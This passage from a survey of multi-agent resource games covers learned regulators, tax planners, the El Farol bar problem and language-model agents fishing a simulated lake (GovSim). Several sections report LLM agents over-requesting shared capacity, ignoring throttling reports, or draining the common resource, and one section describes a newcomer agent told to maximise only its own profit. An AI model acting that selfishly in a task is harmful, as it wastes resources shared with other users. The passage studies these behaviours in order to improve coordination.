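The narrow ban works because a firm's profit falls equally fast on both sides of its most profitable output. If its rival makes 27, that output is 40.5. Outputs of 27 and 54 are both 13.5 units away, so each earns a profit of 1,458. If the ban reaches slightly above 54, the firm strictly prefers 27.

The exact edge of the ban matters. If the firms could make either 27 or 54, it would also be an equilibrium for one to make 27 and the other 54. Their joint profit would then be 2,187, compared with 2,592 under no rule, so a ban can create an equilibrium that is worse than the one it removed.

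For this reason, Oesterle and Sharon judge every rule by its worst equilibrium. Their method, SOAR, finds that equilibrium, forbids a small interval around each action in it, and repeats the process on the restricted game, keeping the best rule it finds. It can skip many other rules, because the worst equilibrium survives any ban that leaves all its actions available. SOAR calculates rules rather than finding them by trial and error, so it needs the firms' payoffs in advance. For markets of many sizes, it found bans that covered about 25 per cent of the range and raised profits by about 12.5 per cent, as the theory predicts.

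The "welfare" in this example is the firms' profit alone. Under the ban, customers buy 54 units at a price of 66 instead of 72 units at 48. Their benefit, measured as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, falls from 2,592 to 1,458, a loss of 1,134, while the firms gain 324. If the regulator also counted customers' benefit, it would not impose this ban.

Some games have no useful ban. Here is one with two actions, simplified from a larger example in Oesterle's thesis.

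| | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|
| **You play b** | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **You play c** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both players choose c, for a total of 8. The best total is 9, with one playing b and the other c. If a ban must apply to both players, banning c reduces the total to 4 and banning b leaves it at 8. A tax of 2 on playing c does better because it makes c less attractive without ruling it out. A player whose opponent plays c now gets 2 from c and 3 from b, so it switches to b, while the opponent still prefers c. The total is 9 if the tax revenue goes back to the players.

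Prices, however, affect people differently. Oesterle compared road closures with tolls on a random network and found that both cut travel times by about 3 per cent, but under tolls a driver's travel time depended on how much that driver cared about money. He had selected the network because closing a road would help, and he chose the closures in advance instead of having a regulator learn them.

### A learned catch limit with fines

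In *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, Cheang, Brandão and Sichman let a regulator learn both a consumption limit and the size of the fine for exceeding it.

Five agents take turns harvesting a shared resource. After each has had a turn, a stock of R units grows by

0.3R(1 − R/50,000).

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it gains 3,750 per cycle, or 750 per agent. But each agent can take up to 1,500 per turn, twice its share of that growth. If all five do this from a starting stock of 20,000, the stock runs out after about four cycles, and they have consumed about 25,000 units. An episode can last 200 cycles, over which a steady harvest of 3,750 per cycle would yield 750,000.

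The regulator observes the stock and how recent growth compares with recent consumption. At regular intervals, it announces a limit l and a fine multiplier λ. An agent that takes c units, where c is above the limit, pays

(c − l)(1 + λ).

Suppose the limit is 750 and λ is 0.5. An agent that takes 1,500 is fined 1,125 and keeps 375, while an agent that obeys keeps 750. For any λ above zero, the fine is larger than the excess catch, so an agent never gains in the short run by breaking the limit. The regulator's reward is proportional to the group's total consumption in the last period.

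Cheang and colleagues compared this system with an ungoverned baseline, in which the regulator was switched off. In the baseline, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in every episode. With the regulator, they also began by taking as much as they could. Around episode 500, the regulator started to lower the limit, and the agents learned to obey. It then gradually moved the limit toward 750, and total consumption ended fairly close to the 750,000 benchmark.

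The gain is large enough to be convincing, although the paper shows only one curve for each condition. It is less clear how much of the baseline's collapse came from selfish incentives, because the researchers didn't also train the agents on the group's total reward. In the orchard, that check separated bad incentives from weak learning.

These fines are also much easier to enforce than those in Ostrom's laboratory, where players paid to punish one another and sometimes punished the wrong person. This regulator observes every violation, never makes a mistake, collects every fine, and pays nothing to do so. An agent that has finished learning therefore faces almost the same situation as under a hard limit. If the regulator caught only a fraction p of violations, the expected fine would exceed the gain only if p(1 + λ) were above 1. With λ at 0.5, it would have to catch more than two-thirds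 of violations.

Cheang and colleagues warn that a badly designed regulator could lead the group to a bad outcome. Their regulator's goal was close to the agents' collective interest. A regulator with a different goal could use the same power over limits and fines to keep the harvest low or to favour its designer.

### A learned tax planner

*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy with 100 people, 10 firms and a government. The people choose where to work, for how long, and what to buy. Firms set wages and prices. The government taxes wages and profits at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 20, and divides the revenue equally among the people. The people, firms and government all learn, and the government's reward is social welfare.

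*Learning Solutions in Large Economic Networks using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2023), a short version of the work, reports taxes that achieve 15 per cent higher welfare than fixed tax rates between 20 and 80 per cent with the same redistribution. None of these baselines is anarchy, so the result shows what a government gains by adjusting its taxes over time but doesn't measure the gain from having taxes at all.

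The gain is also less certain than the single figure suggests. The best fixed rate produced a welfare score of 3,160, while the learned policies scored between 3,000 and 4,000, depending on which of several stable outcomes the economy reached. That range runs from 5 per cent below the best fixed rate to 27 per cent above it. The upper figure doesn't match the paper's statement that the best learned solution gains almost 15 per cent. The researchers ran each experiment with only three random seeds.

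Welfare in this economy can mean the people's utility alone or their utility plus the firms' profits. When profits are included, 400 units of profit count as much as one unit of utility. Under fixed taxes, higher rates made people better off and firms worse off, so a different weight on profits could change which fixed rate is best and how large the improvement looks.

A true ungoverned baseline would be easy to define, by setting both taxes to zero, but harder to interpret, because when all the agents learn independently from the start, they often end up in a state where nobody works or produces anything. For example, a firm that sets a very high price while experimenting sells nothing, and people who can't buy anything have no reason to work. Curry and colleagues avoid this by training the people first, then the firms, and finally the government. They also let firms export goods to an outside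 market that buys at any price above a minimum. Without exports, most runs still got stuck with very low wages and little work.

Comparing the learned taxes with an untaxed economy that had collapsed in this way would make the taxes look very valuable, even if they had nothing to do with the recovery. A fair comparison would use the same staged training and export market, with taxes held at zero.

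Curry and colleagues also tested whether the outcomes were stable by freezing two of the three groups and training the third further. The people improved their reward by less than 3 per cent, the firms by less than 10 and the government by less than 1. But all 100 people share one neural network and all 10 firms share another, so the members of each group changed policy together. The test doesn't show whether one firm could gain by undercutting the other nine, or one worker by working less while everyone else carried on, as each would be free to do under anarchy.

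## Agents competing for limited capacity

A tax or a catch limit changes how much each agent takes. With some resources, such as a charging point or a slot on a server, an agent either gets a place or doesn't, so there is no amount to adjust. Unlike a fish stock, these resources fully recover by the next round, so agents only have to avoid turning up at the same time. But one agent too many can spoil the resource for everybody, whereas an extra driver slows a road only slightly.

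### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard version of this problem in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, N people separately decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most C of them come. They know past attendance but not each other's plans. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if all expect a quiet night, all go and the bar is packed.

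Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use a common payoff rule. An agent earns 1 if it goes and at most C come, or if it stays away and more than C come. Otherwise it loses 1. As a benchmark, they let every agent flip a weighted coin and enter with probability C/N, so that on average exactly C agents come. With seven agents and two places, that probability is 2/7, and the chance that at most two come is

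(5/7)⁷ + 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ + 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The bar is therefore overloaded in about 32 per cent of rounds. The table compares this way of deciding with others, assuming that an overloaded resource serves nobody.

| How the seven agents decide | Rounds with overload | Places used per round |
|---|---|---|
| A rota sends two at a time | 0% | 2.00 |
| Each enters with probability 1/7 | 7% | 0.79 |
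| Each enters with probability 2/7 | 32% | 0.90 |
| Each enters with probability 0.34 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Each enters with probability 1/2 | 77% | 0.38 |

At a probability of 0.34, going and staying away are equally likely to win, so this is the selfish equilibrium for agents who all behave alike. It has more overload than the benchmark because the rule penalises agents for staying away when there is room.

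A worse equilibrium is for the same three agents to enter every time. Nobody gets a place, but none of the three can gain by leaving, since an agent who stays away when only two people are in the bar also loses. Total payoff is even higher than when the bar is used perfectly, because the four agents at home all win when three enter, while only the two entrants win when two enter. Total payoff is therefore a poor measure of welfare in this game when places are scarce, and counting overloads and places used is better.

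### Seven small language models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, applied the same payoff rule to seven agents running small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. He has in mind devices such as medical monitors or cars that must decide without help from a central computer.

In each round, a model reads recent attendance as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. A program outside the agent adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, f, is the model's forecast that there will be room. The agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it enters with probability

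pf + (1 − p)(1 − f).

If f is 0.1, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and enters 10 per cent of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and enters 90 per cent of the time. At p = 0.5, the agent enters half the time whatever the forecast.

Johnson compares five levels of what he calls sophistication. The first has identical models, and the second adds learning, which adjusts p but leaves the language model unchanged. The third has different models without learning, the fourth adds learning, and the fifth also sorts agents into groups with similar dispositions, which he calls tribes, after *Lord of the Flies*. He calculated the results for the first two levels and ran the other three with 20 random seeds and 500 rounds per seed for each capacity from one to six.

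When capacity was below about half the population, the simplest level had the least overload, and the levels that combined different models with learning had much more. Above half, the order reversed, and overload at the combined levels fell to nearly zero. Grouping had a smaller, opposite effect. With 15 agents, it cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 per cent. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should run "identical cheap firmware", and that with five charging points it should invest in different models that learn.

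### What a fair coin would do

Agents at the simplest level have an advantage that the level's name does not suggest, because Johnson sets their entry probability to exactly C/N instead of making them work it out. A designer would have to know both numbers and program the ratio into every device. Identical firmware without this knowledge could do badly. If each car entered half the time, the seven cars would overload the two charging points in 77 per cent of rounds.

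Agents that flip a fair coin to decide whether to enter, regardless of capacity, also reproduce the main pattern in the results. The table shows how often seven agents overload the resource when each enters with probability C/N and when each enters with probability 1/2.

| Capacity | Overload at C/N | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
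| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse up to a capacity of three and better from four onward, the same crossover Johnson finds. His most sophisticated population overloaded a single place in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the coin's 94 per cent. Any population that sends about half its members regardless of capacity will produce this pattern, however sophisticated they are.

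The experiment's design favours such a population. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and average one half, so if all the models made the same forecast, an average of 3.5 agents would enter whatever that forecast was. Learning could change this, but Johnson reports that in the grouped population about three or four agents still entered when there was room for more. The study therefore gives little evidence that intelligence itself does harm, though it does show that this kind of learning failed to match demand to capacity.

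Johnson also added the grouping. A program outside the language models tracks each agent's loyalty and moves it to another group when loyalty falls too low. The agents usually settled into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent alone. Grouping helps when places are scarce because a bloc of three causes smaller surges than seven agents moving together. Johnson acknowledges that nobody knows whether real devices would form such groups by themselves.

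In his most striking result, grouped agents who followed their forecasts when there was a single place won 84 per cent of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5 per cent. Most of these wins did not give the agent access to the resource. An agent that enters can win only in the 8.5 per cent of rounds without overload, so at least 75.5 of the 84 percentage points must come from staying out while the system was overloaded, which for a car means not charging its battery.

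Under the formula, if the models forecast only a 10 per cent chance of room, three agents that oppose the forecasts each enter 90 per cent of the time, and at least two enter together in 97 per cent of rounds. Agents that follow the forecasts stay out and collect the reward. But when three agents keep entering for one place, each could win by staying out, so this overload is not an equilibrium and suggests that the agents learn poorly.

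### Larger models that ask too often

Mori and Johnson told commercial language models how many agents and places there were and instructed them to maximise their own payoff. With four agents and two places, a group of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 per cent. Both rates were worse than the 31.25 per cent expected if each agent decided by coin flip.

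The coin is a hard standard for selfish agents to meet, however. If selfish agents all behave alike, the equilibrium in this game is for each to enter about 65 per cent of the time, which overloads 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as expected from the incentives, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning makes the agents act in step. If p is the chance that an agent enters and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of demand is

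Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of demand is two and a half times what it would be if the agents chose independently. But correlation can't fully explain the larger models' overloads. Overload means at least three requests in a round, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent requires an average of at least 2.175 requests per round, more than the two places available. The agents were requesting places too often, and their requests may also have been correlated.

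It is also uncertain whether model size made the difference. The runs also varied in personality prompts and in how the agents randomised, which Mori and Johnson warn could have distorted the comparison. Prompts alone had a large effect. With three agents and one place, larger models told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds and those told to be optimistic did so in 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at the selfish equilibrium.

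Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents into three "tribes" after play, based on how the agents had behaved. The tribes did not form as groups during play. Nearly half the agents requested a place in about 85 per cent of rounds and rarely got one. A quarter requested a place in only 20 per cent of rounds, and their longest waits for one averaged more than 73 rounds. No tribe settled near the benchmark. Since the agents could not communicate, the sorting is not evidence that they coordinated.

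### A race for computing power

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents choose how much to request. Five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round, and each requests between 2 and 8. If the total request X is above 20, an agent that requested x receives only

x(20/X)².

The server then delivers 400/X units in total, so the total falls as requests rise. Each agent receives 4 units if everyone requests 4, but only 2 if everyone requests 8.

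A selfish agent should still request 8. Under throttling, its share keeps growing as long as it requests less than the other four combined, which it practically always does. The only equilibrium is therefore for all five agents to request the maximum, and the price of anarchy, measured in computing power, is 2. This is a social dilemma, whereas agents at the El Farol bar mostly need a way to take turns.

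Huang and colleagues prompted each agent to do its own task well and to avoid throttling. They varied which goal came first, or gave no order. Putting the agent's own task first gave the worst results, but throttling remained in all three conditions, even though the agents received a report on it after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back.

The experiment lasted only five rounds per run, with three repetitions, so it can't show whether the agents would have learned restraint later. Huang and colleagues suggest that hard constraints may be necessary but did not test any. In theory, a limit of 4 units per agent would remove all throttling, although it would waste capacity if some tasks needed more than others.

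### Places left empty

Agents that crowd one resource may leave another idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server B can process two jobs per round. Server A breaks down and then recovers enough to process six, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable.

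The first obstacle is getting an agent to try server A. In a controlled test with two models, agents did not try A in any of 1,152 decisions when the instructions did not mention that it could recover. When a short note explained that it could, between 1 and 99 per cent of agents tried A, depending on the model and the layout of the report.

The second obstacle appears once everyone knows that A works. In the final round, nine jobs remain and the servers can process eight. If all nine agents choose A, A processes six and B processes none. This is not an equilibrium, since each agent has a 6 in 9 chance at A but would be certain to succeed by switching to B. Seven agents at A and two at B is an equilibrium, and it uses the servers' full capacity.

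Agents with identical information can't easily work out which of them should use which server. If each independently chooses the larger server, A, with the same probability, they complete the most jobs, 7.40 on average, when that probability is 74 per cent. At the selfish equilibrium they choose A 81 per cent of the time and complete 7.29 jobs, so selfishness reduces the number of completed jobs only slightly here. But with four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose A and completed about 6.0 jobs. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. For two of the models whose agents crowded A, telling the agents how many others were competing did not solve the crowding.

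Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without explaining it. This meaningless difference between agents helped some models more. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The last two columns use the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups, so the gain must come from differences within a group. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept sending everyone to A. Its agents spread out only when instructed to choose B if their number was below 0.22. The most successful version of the instruction also told them to choose A otherwise, and with it Haiku and Sol both completed 7.46 jobs. Nobody enforced the instruction, but the split it produces is close to the selfish equilibrium,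 so an agent would gain little by ignoring it.

Crowding is not always wasteful. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had a second round in which to finish, they rushed to server A in the same way but still completed every job they could have. Counting how many agents make the same choice is therefore not enough to show a loss.

### The price of monarchy

If a few agents hold back, they may relieve congestion for everyone, and the benefit can be large where delay rises steeply with traffic. *A Few Good Agents* (Oh and Smith, 2008) illustrates this with a version of Pigou's two roads in which a metro replaces the wide road. Suppose five commuters out of 100 take the metro. If driving time is proportional to traffic, average travel time falls by 5 per cent. If driving time rises with the tenth power of traffic, the average falls by 38 per cent.

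The gain lasts only if the others don't respond. Suppose two of the seven agents at the bar with two places never go, while the other five keep entering with probability 2/7. Overload falls from 32 to 14 per cent. But the selfish equilibrium for the remaining five is to enter half the time, which causes overload in 50 per cent of rounds, more than the 45 per cent when all seven play their own selfish equilibrium. The two who stay home get nothing.

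Oh and Smith let agents organise themselves. In their version of El Farol, 100 agents compete for 60 places, and each learns from its rewards whether to lead, follow a leader or act alone. A leader forecasts attendance, estimates how many outsiders will come, and sends only as many of its followers as will fit. It chooses who goes at random so that every follower gets a turn. If 50 agents follow a leader that forecasts an attendance of 70, the leader assumes that 35 outsiders will come and sends 25 followers.

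Without leaders, agents at the selfish equilibrium behave like 100 people who each enter the bar with probability 0.6. Average attendance is exactly 60, but nightly attendance varies enough to overcrowd the bar on almost half of all nights. The average reward is 0.007, compared with 0.6 if exactly 60 always came. Average attendance doesn't show this loss, just as the average didn't show the loss for the drivers who kept switching roads together.

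With leaders, the results came very close to the optimum when the population was fixed and everyone could see past attendance. They still beat the selfish equilibrium when one or two agents were replaced every night, though more agents then acted alone. One reason to leave a leader is that its followers make room for outsiders. In the example above, 70 per cent of outsiders get into the bar but only 50 per cent of followers do.

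Oh and Smith call the cost of such coordination the *price of monarchy*, which compares a system's communication cost with that of a system whose agents do not communicate. A message costs more when more agents share the same leader, so a single central administrator has the highest communication cost. The price runs from 1 with no communication to 2.72 with a central administrator, but the upper figure comes from the exponential formula Oh and Smith chose and does not measure money or time.

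They also define the price of anarchy differently from most researchers, as the shortfall from a reward of 1 divided by the shortfall at the optimum. At the selfish equilibrium it is 0.993/0.4, or 2.48. The prices of anarchy and monarchy use different units, so subtracting one from the other can't show whether a leader is worth having. The price of monarchy also counts only messages, so it would be the same for a leader who always sent its friends to the bar and kept everyone else at home.

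## Language-model agents fishing a lake without binding rules

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts groups of language-model agents in charge of a fishing lake in a simulation called GovSim. The agents can talk to each other, unlike the orchard's learners. They can also permanently destroy the resource, unlike the players in Ostrom's laboratory game or the users of an overloaded server, which works again in the next round.

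### The rules of the lake

Five agents, usually all running on the same model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and all five fish at once. If they ask for more than the lake contains, the program shares out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
2. A "mayor", who has no power over anyone, announces what each agent caught.
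3. The agents talk in a group chat and note down what they want to remember.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Otherwise the run stops after 12 months. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its long-run income and don't mention a final month. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds on a pasture and the other with factory owners on a river.

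If the agents catch a total of 50 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100. The agents can repeat this indefinitely, and after 12 months each will have caught 120 tons. The table shows what happens if they try to catch 70 tons a month instead.

| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left in lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 (all there is) | 0 | 0 |

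The group catches 130 tons in two months and nothing after that, whereas with restraint it would catch 600 tons in a year. After the first month, the agents could still save the lake. Catching 30 tons a month would hold the stock at 60 tons, and catching only 10 tons for one month would refill the lake. Each ton the group overfishes from a full lake reduces the next month's stock by two tons.

### Restraint and collapse are both equilibria

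A selfish agent has good reason to hold back if the others do. If four agents always take 10 tons each month, the fifth can take the other 60 tons now and end the fishery, or take 10 tons a month and have 120 after a year. Restraint is worthwhile for the fifth agent if it values a ton next month at least five-sixths as much as a ton this month. If all five are this patient, everyone taking 10 tons a month is an equilibrium, even without threats.

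But if the other four ask for the whole lake, there will be no fish next month whatever the fifth agent does, so it should ask for the whole lake too. This is also an equilibrium, and it gives each agent about 20 tons in total. Over 12 months, the price of anarchy is therefore 600/100, or 6, while the price of stability is 1. (If the agents knew which month was the last, the backward reasoning from Ostrom's game would leave only the bad equilibrium.)

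A lake can also survive while one agent exploits the rest, which a measure of survival alone would not detect. If one agent takes 30 tons a month and the other four cut back to 5 each, the lake stays full and the greedy agent catches three times its equal share.

### The original results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The table pools the 15 runs for some of the models.

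| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent (120 possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

No model kept the resource going in more than 54 per cent of its runs. These models are now more than two years old, so the figure is not a limit on what language models can do.

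Many of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month and ended with 20 units per agent, which is what the bad equilibrium yields. They made this decision before the chat opened, so they could not talk each other out of it.

### Talking, and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested the value of talking by removing the chat for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Overuse rose by 21 or 22 per cent (the paper gives both figures). When they could chat, the agents usually agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. They made excuses or punished somebody in only about 1 per cent of their messages, so they seem to have managed without the scolding that Ostrom's players used.

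The researchers also tested whether an established group could cope with a selfish outsider. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish cooperation. A fifth then joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and unaware of what the group had agreed. If the newcomer takes 30 tons while the others take 10 each, the total is the 70 tons from the table above.

The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. Equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, fell from 0.94 to 0.72. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer caught a lot of fish in its first month, then caught less after the others talked to it. The group had no way to force it to cut back, and the experiment doesn't show how persuasion would work on an agent determined to ignore it.

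### The fishery a year later

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newly tested DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run. The smaller models' fisheries collapsed within two months. These results are consistent with the original 54 per cent, because that figure also includes the pasture and the river, where models did worse.

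The three successful models caught different amounts of fish. GPT-4-turbo caught the full 120 tons per agent, but GPT-4o caught only 71. Since GPT-4o never overfished, its lake stayed full, and each agent left about 4 tons a month that it could have taken safely. Agents can therefore have a survival rate of 100 per cent and still lose 40 per cent of the welfare available to them.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one group. GPT-4o-mini on its own emptied the lake in the first month.

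| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught more than the rest and proposed that each agent catch 10 tons, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. With two weak agents, the first catch had already depleted the lake before this persuasion happened, and only one run in three survived. The choice of strong model also mattered. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, although groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect record.

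### Mistake or selfishness?

A GovSim agent is told to maximise its income and then writes an answer, whereas the orchard's learners adjust their networks to increase a reward. The agent's answer depends on its training, the prompt and how well it can predict what will happen to the lake. It may hold back because it has learned to be fair, or empty the lake because it forgot to leave fish to breed.

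GPT-4o-mini probably made the second mistake. In all three fishery runs, each of its agents caught exactly 20 tons in the first month. If each agent had tried to take the whole lake and the fish had been split at random, the catches would rarely have been so even. The agents seem to have divided 100 tons by five to get a fair share, and ignored the next month.

One way to test for such mistakes is to give the agents better information without changing their incentives. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. They call this *universalization*, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The added sentence extended survival by four months on average and raised the catch by 29 units per agent.

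The added sentence contains both a moral idea and a number, and Curvo and colleagues' results suggest that the number accounted for much of its effect. With the sentence, GPT-4o's catch rose from 71 to 116 tons per agent. An appeal to conscience would hardly make a cautious agent fish more, but learning the safe limit would. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking some agents to imagine everyone doing the same, without giving a number, and telling others only that the lake shrinks if the total catch exceeds 50 tons.

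Curvo and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in a different story, in which agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the house unliveable. The table gives the average number of months that six of the weaker models lasted.

| Model | Fishery | Fishery with safe catch stated | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
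| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

For the first three models, selfish incentives can't be the main cause of the collapse, because stating the safe catch prevented it without changing the incentives. The results from the rubbish scenario are harder to interpret. Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents work harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain, and note that the agents discussed a rota for cleaning but never for fishing. It may also be that a model simply tends to answer with large numbers, which would lead it to overfish the lake and keep the house very clean.

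Piatti and colleagues tested the models' reasoning directly, with 150 problems for each of four skills. No model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 per cent of the time when asked for a single harvest decision outside the group. Models that were better at predicting the stock or calculating the safe catch kept the resource going for longer. These correlations support the idea that poor reasoning causes collapse, but they can't prove it, because stronger models tend to be better at many things at once.

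Two further experiments would separate mistakes from selfishness more clearly. A model could fish the lake alone, as a single learner did in the orchard. Overfishing would then reduce only its own future catch, so a collapse would have to come from error or extreme impatience. Researchers could also give a model four programmed companions. If the companions always take 10 tons each, a patient selfish agent will take 10 as well. If they cut their own catch whenever someone overfishes, a selfish agent that understands the lake will take more, but a fair-minded one won't.

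### Five agents that cannot talk

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication, using the newer model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They varied only the steps the agents had to reason through before acting. The table shows how long the resource lasted over 50 games per version, apparently as an average percentage of the 12 rounds.

| What each agent does before it acts | Fishery | Pasture | River |
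|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the most useful action | 47 | 21 | 12 |
| Predicts the others' actions and responds | 63 | 20 | 14 |
| Infers the others' intentions and plans around them | 29 | 12 | 8 |
| Rejects any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention | 84 | 50 | 44 |
| Works out how the team should divide the task | 99 | 72 | 85 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction makes outcomes worse in this game, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This reasoning leads to the bad equilibrium, though it is sound for each agent. The argument fits the results for agents that inferred intentions, which did worst in all three versions. But prediction doesn't always make things worse, since in the fishery, agents that predicted actions did better than agents that only looked for the most useful action.

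The last row shows the researchers' own method, Theory of Scene. Each agent writes down whether the situation already assigns work to particular agents, and whether the task requires them to act together, divide something up or take turns. It then plans for the whole team and does its own part. Without the first question, average survival over the three versions fell from 85 to 58. The agents then divided up the resource's full capacity instead of the part that would grow back, much as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done.

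The large differences between the rows show that the payoffs and the lack of communication are not enough to make the lake collapse, but they don't show that better reasoning alone prevented collapse. An agent that has to plan for a team may also care more about the team, so the method could have changed its goal. A test would be to give an agent the same reasoning steps along with the greedy newcomer's instructions. If it still limited its catch among restrained companions that gave way to it, a changed goal would be the less likely explanation.

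### Groups of 64 and more

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made much larger groups practical by asking each model for a strategy only once. The model describes the strategy in words and then turns it into a computer program, which plays all 20 rounds. Half the prompts are for a selfish strategy and half are for one that serves the group. The programs can't communicate, and the only information they get is how many players held back in the previous round.

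In their common-pool game, each of n players takes either a small share of the stock, 1/(2n), or a large one, 1/n. If everyone takes the small share of a full stock, the remaining half grows back completely, but if everyone takes the large share, nothing is left. The temptation to take the large share grows with the size of the group. When everybody else takes the small share, a player that always takes the large one earns about 15 per cent more over 20 rounds in a group of four, because it soon suffers from the damage it does. In a group of 64, it earns about 97 per cent more, because its effect on the stock is tiny.

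Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users with higher rewards. They measured welfare on a scale from 0, the lowest possible total reward, to 100, the highest.

| Players per group | Users who choose the group-minded attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91 |
| 64 | 19% | 15 |

Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for this collapse, because selfish strategies earned higher payoffs in the large groups and imitation spread them. The result is still not a forecast of what real users would do, since it assumes that they see each other's payoffs and switch freely, and it depends on how strong imitation is. It also comes from three small, cheap models that wrote their strategies with little reasoning.

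Even when every program in a group of 64 was meant to serve the group, those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only about half the possible welfare, while those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well. Gemini's programs may have used a rule like the one in another of the study's games, where its strategies for serving the group mostly cooperated only if all three other players had just done so. Such a rule can work among four players but is very fragile among 64.

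### Agents that have to discover the payoffs

GovSim's instructions explain how fast the fish breed, and a model may have read about similar games in training. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues therefore gave their agents no payoff formula. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing and has to learn from experience how that affects the lake and its own wealth. It also uses up a fixed amount of wealth every round and starves if it runs out. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

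The agents have two ways to align their behaviour. They can see how a few others fared and imitate the successful ones. They can also each propose a rule in plain language, such as a limit on fishing, and vote on the proposals. The program announces the winner but doesn't enforce it. The agents may pay to punish one another, however, so this is not a strictly ungoverned baseline. (The next section covers binding rules and enforcement in GovSim.)

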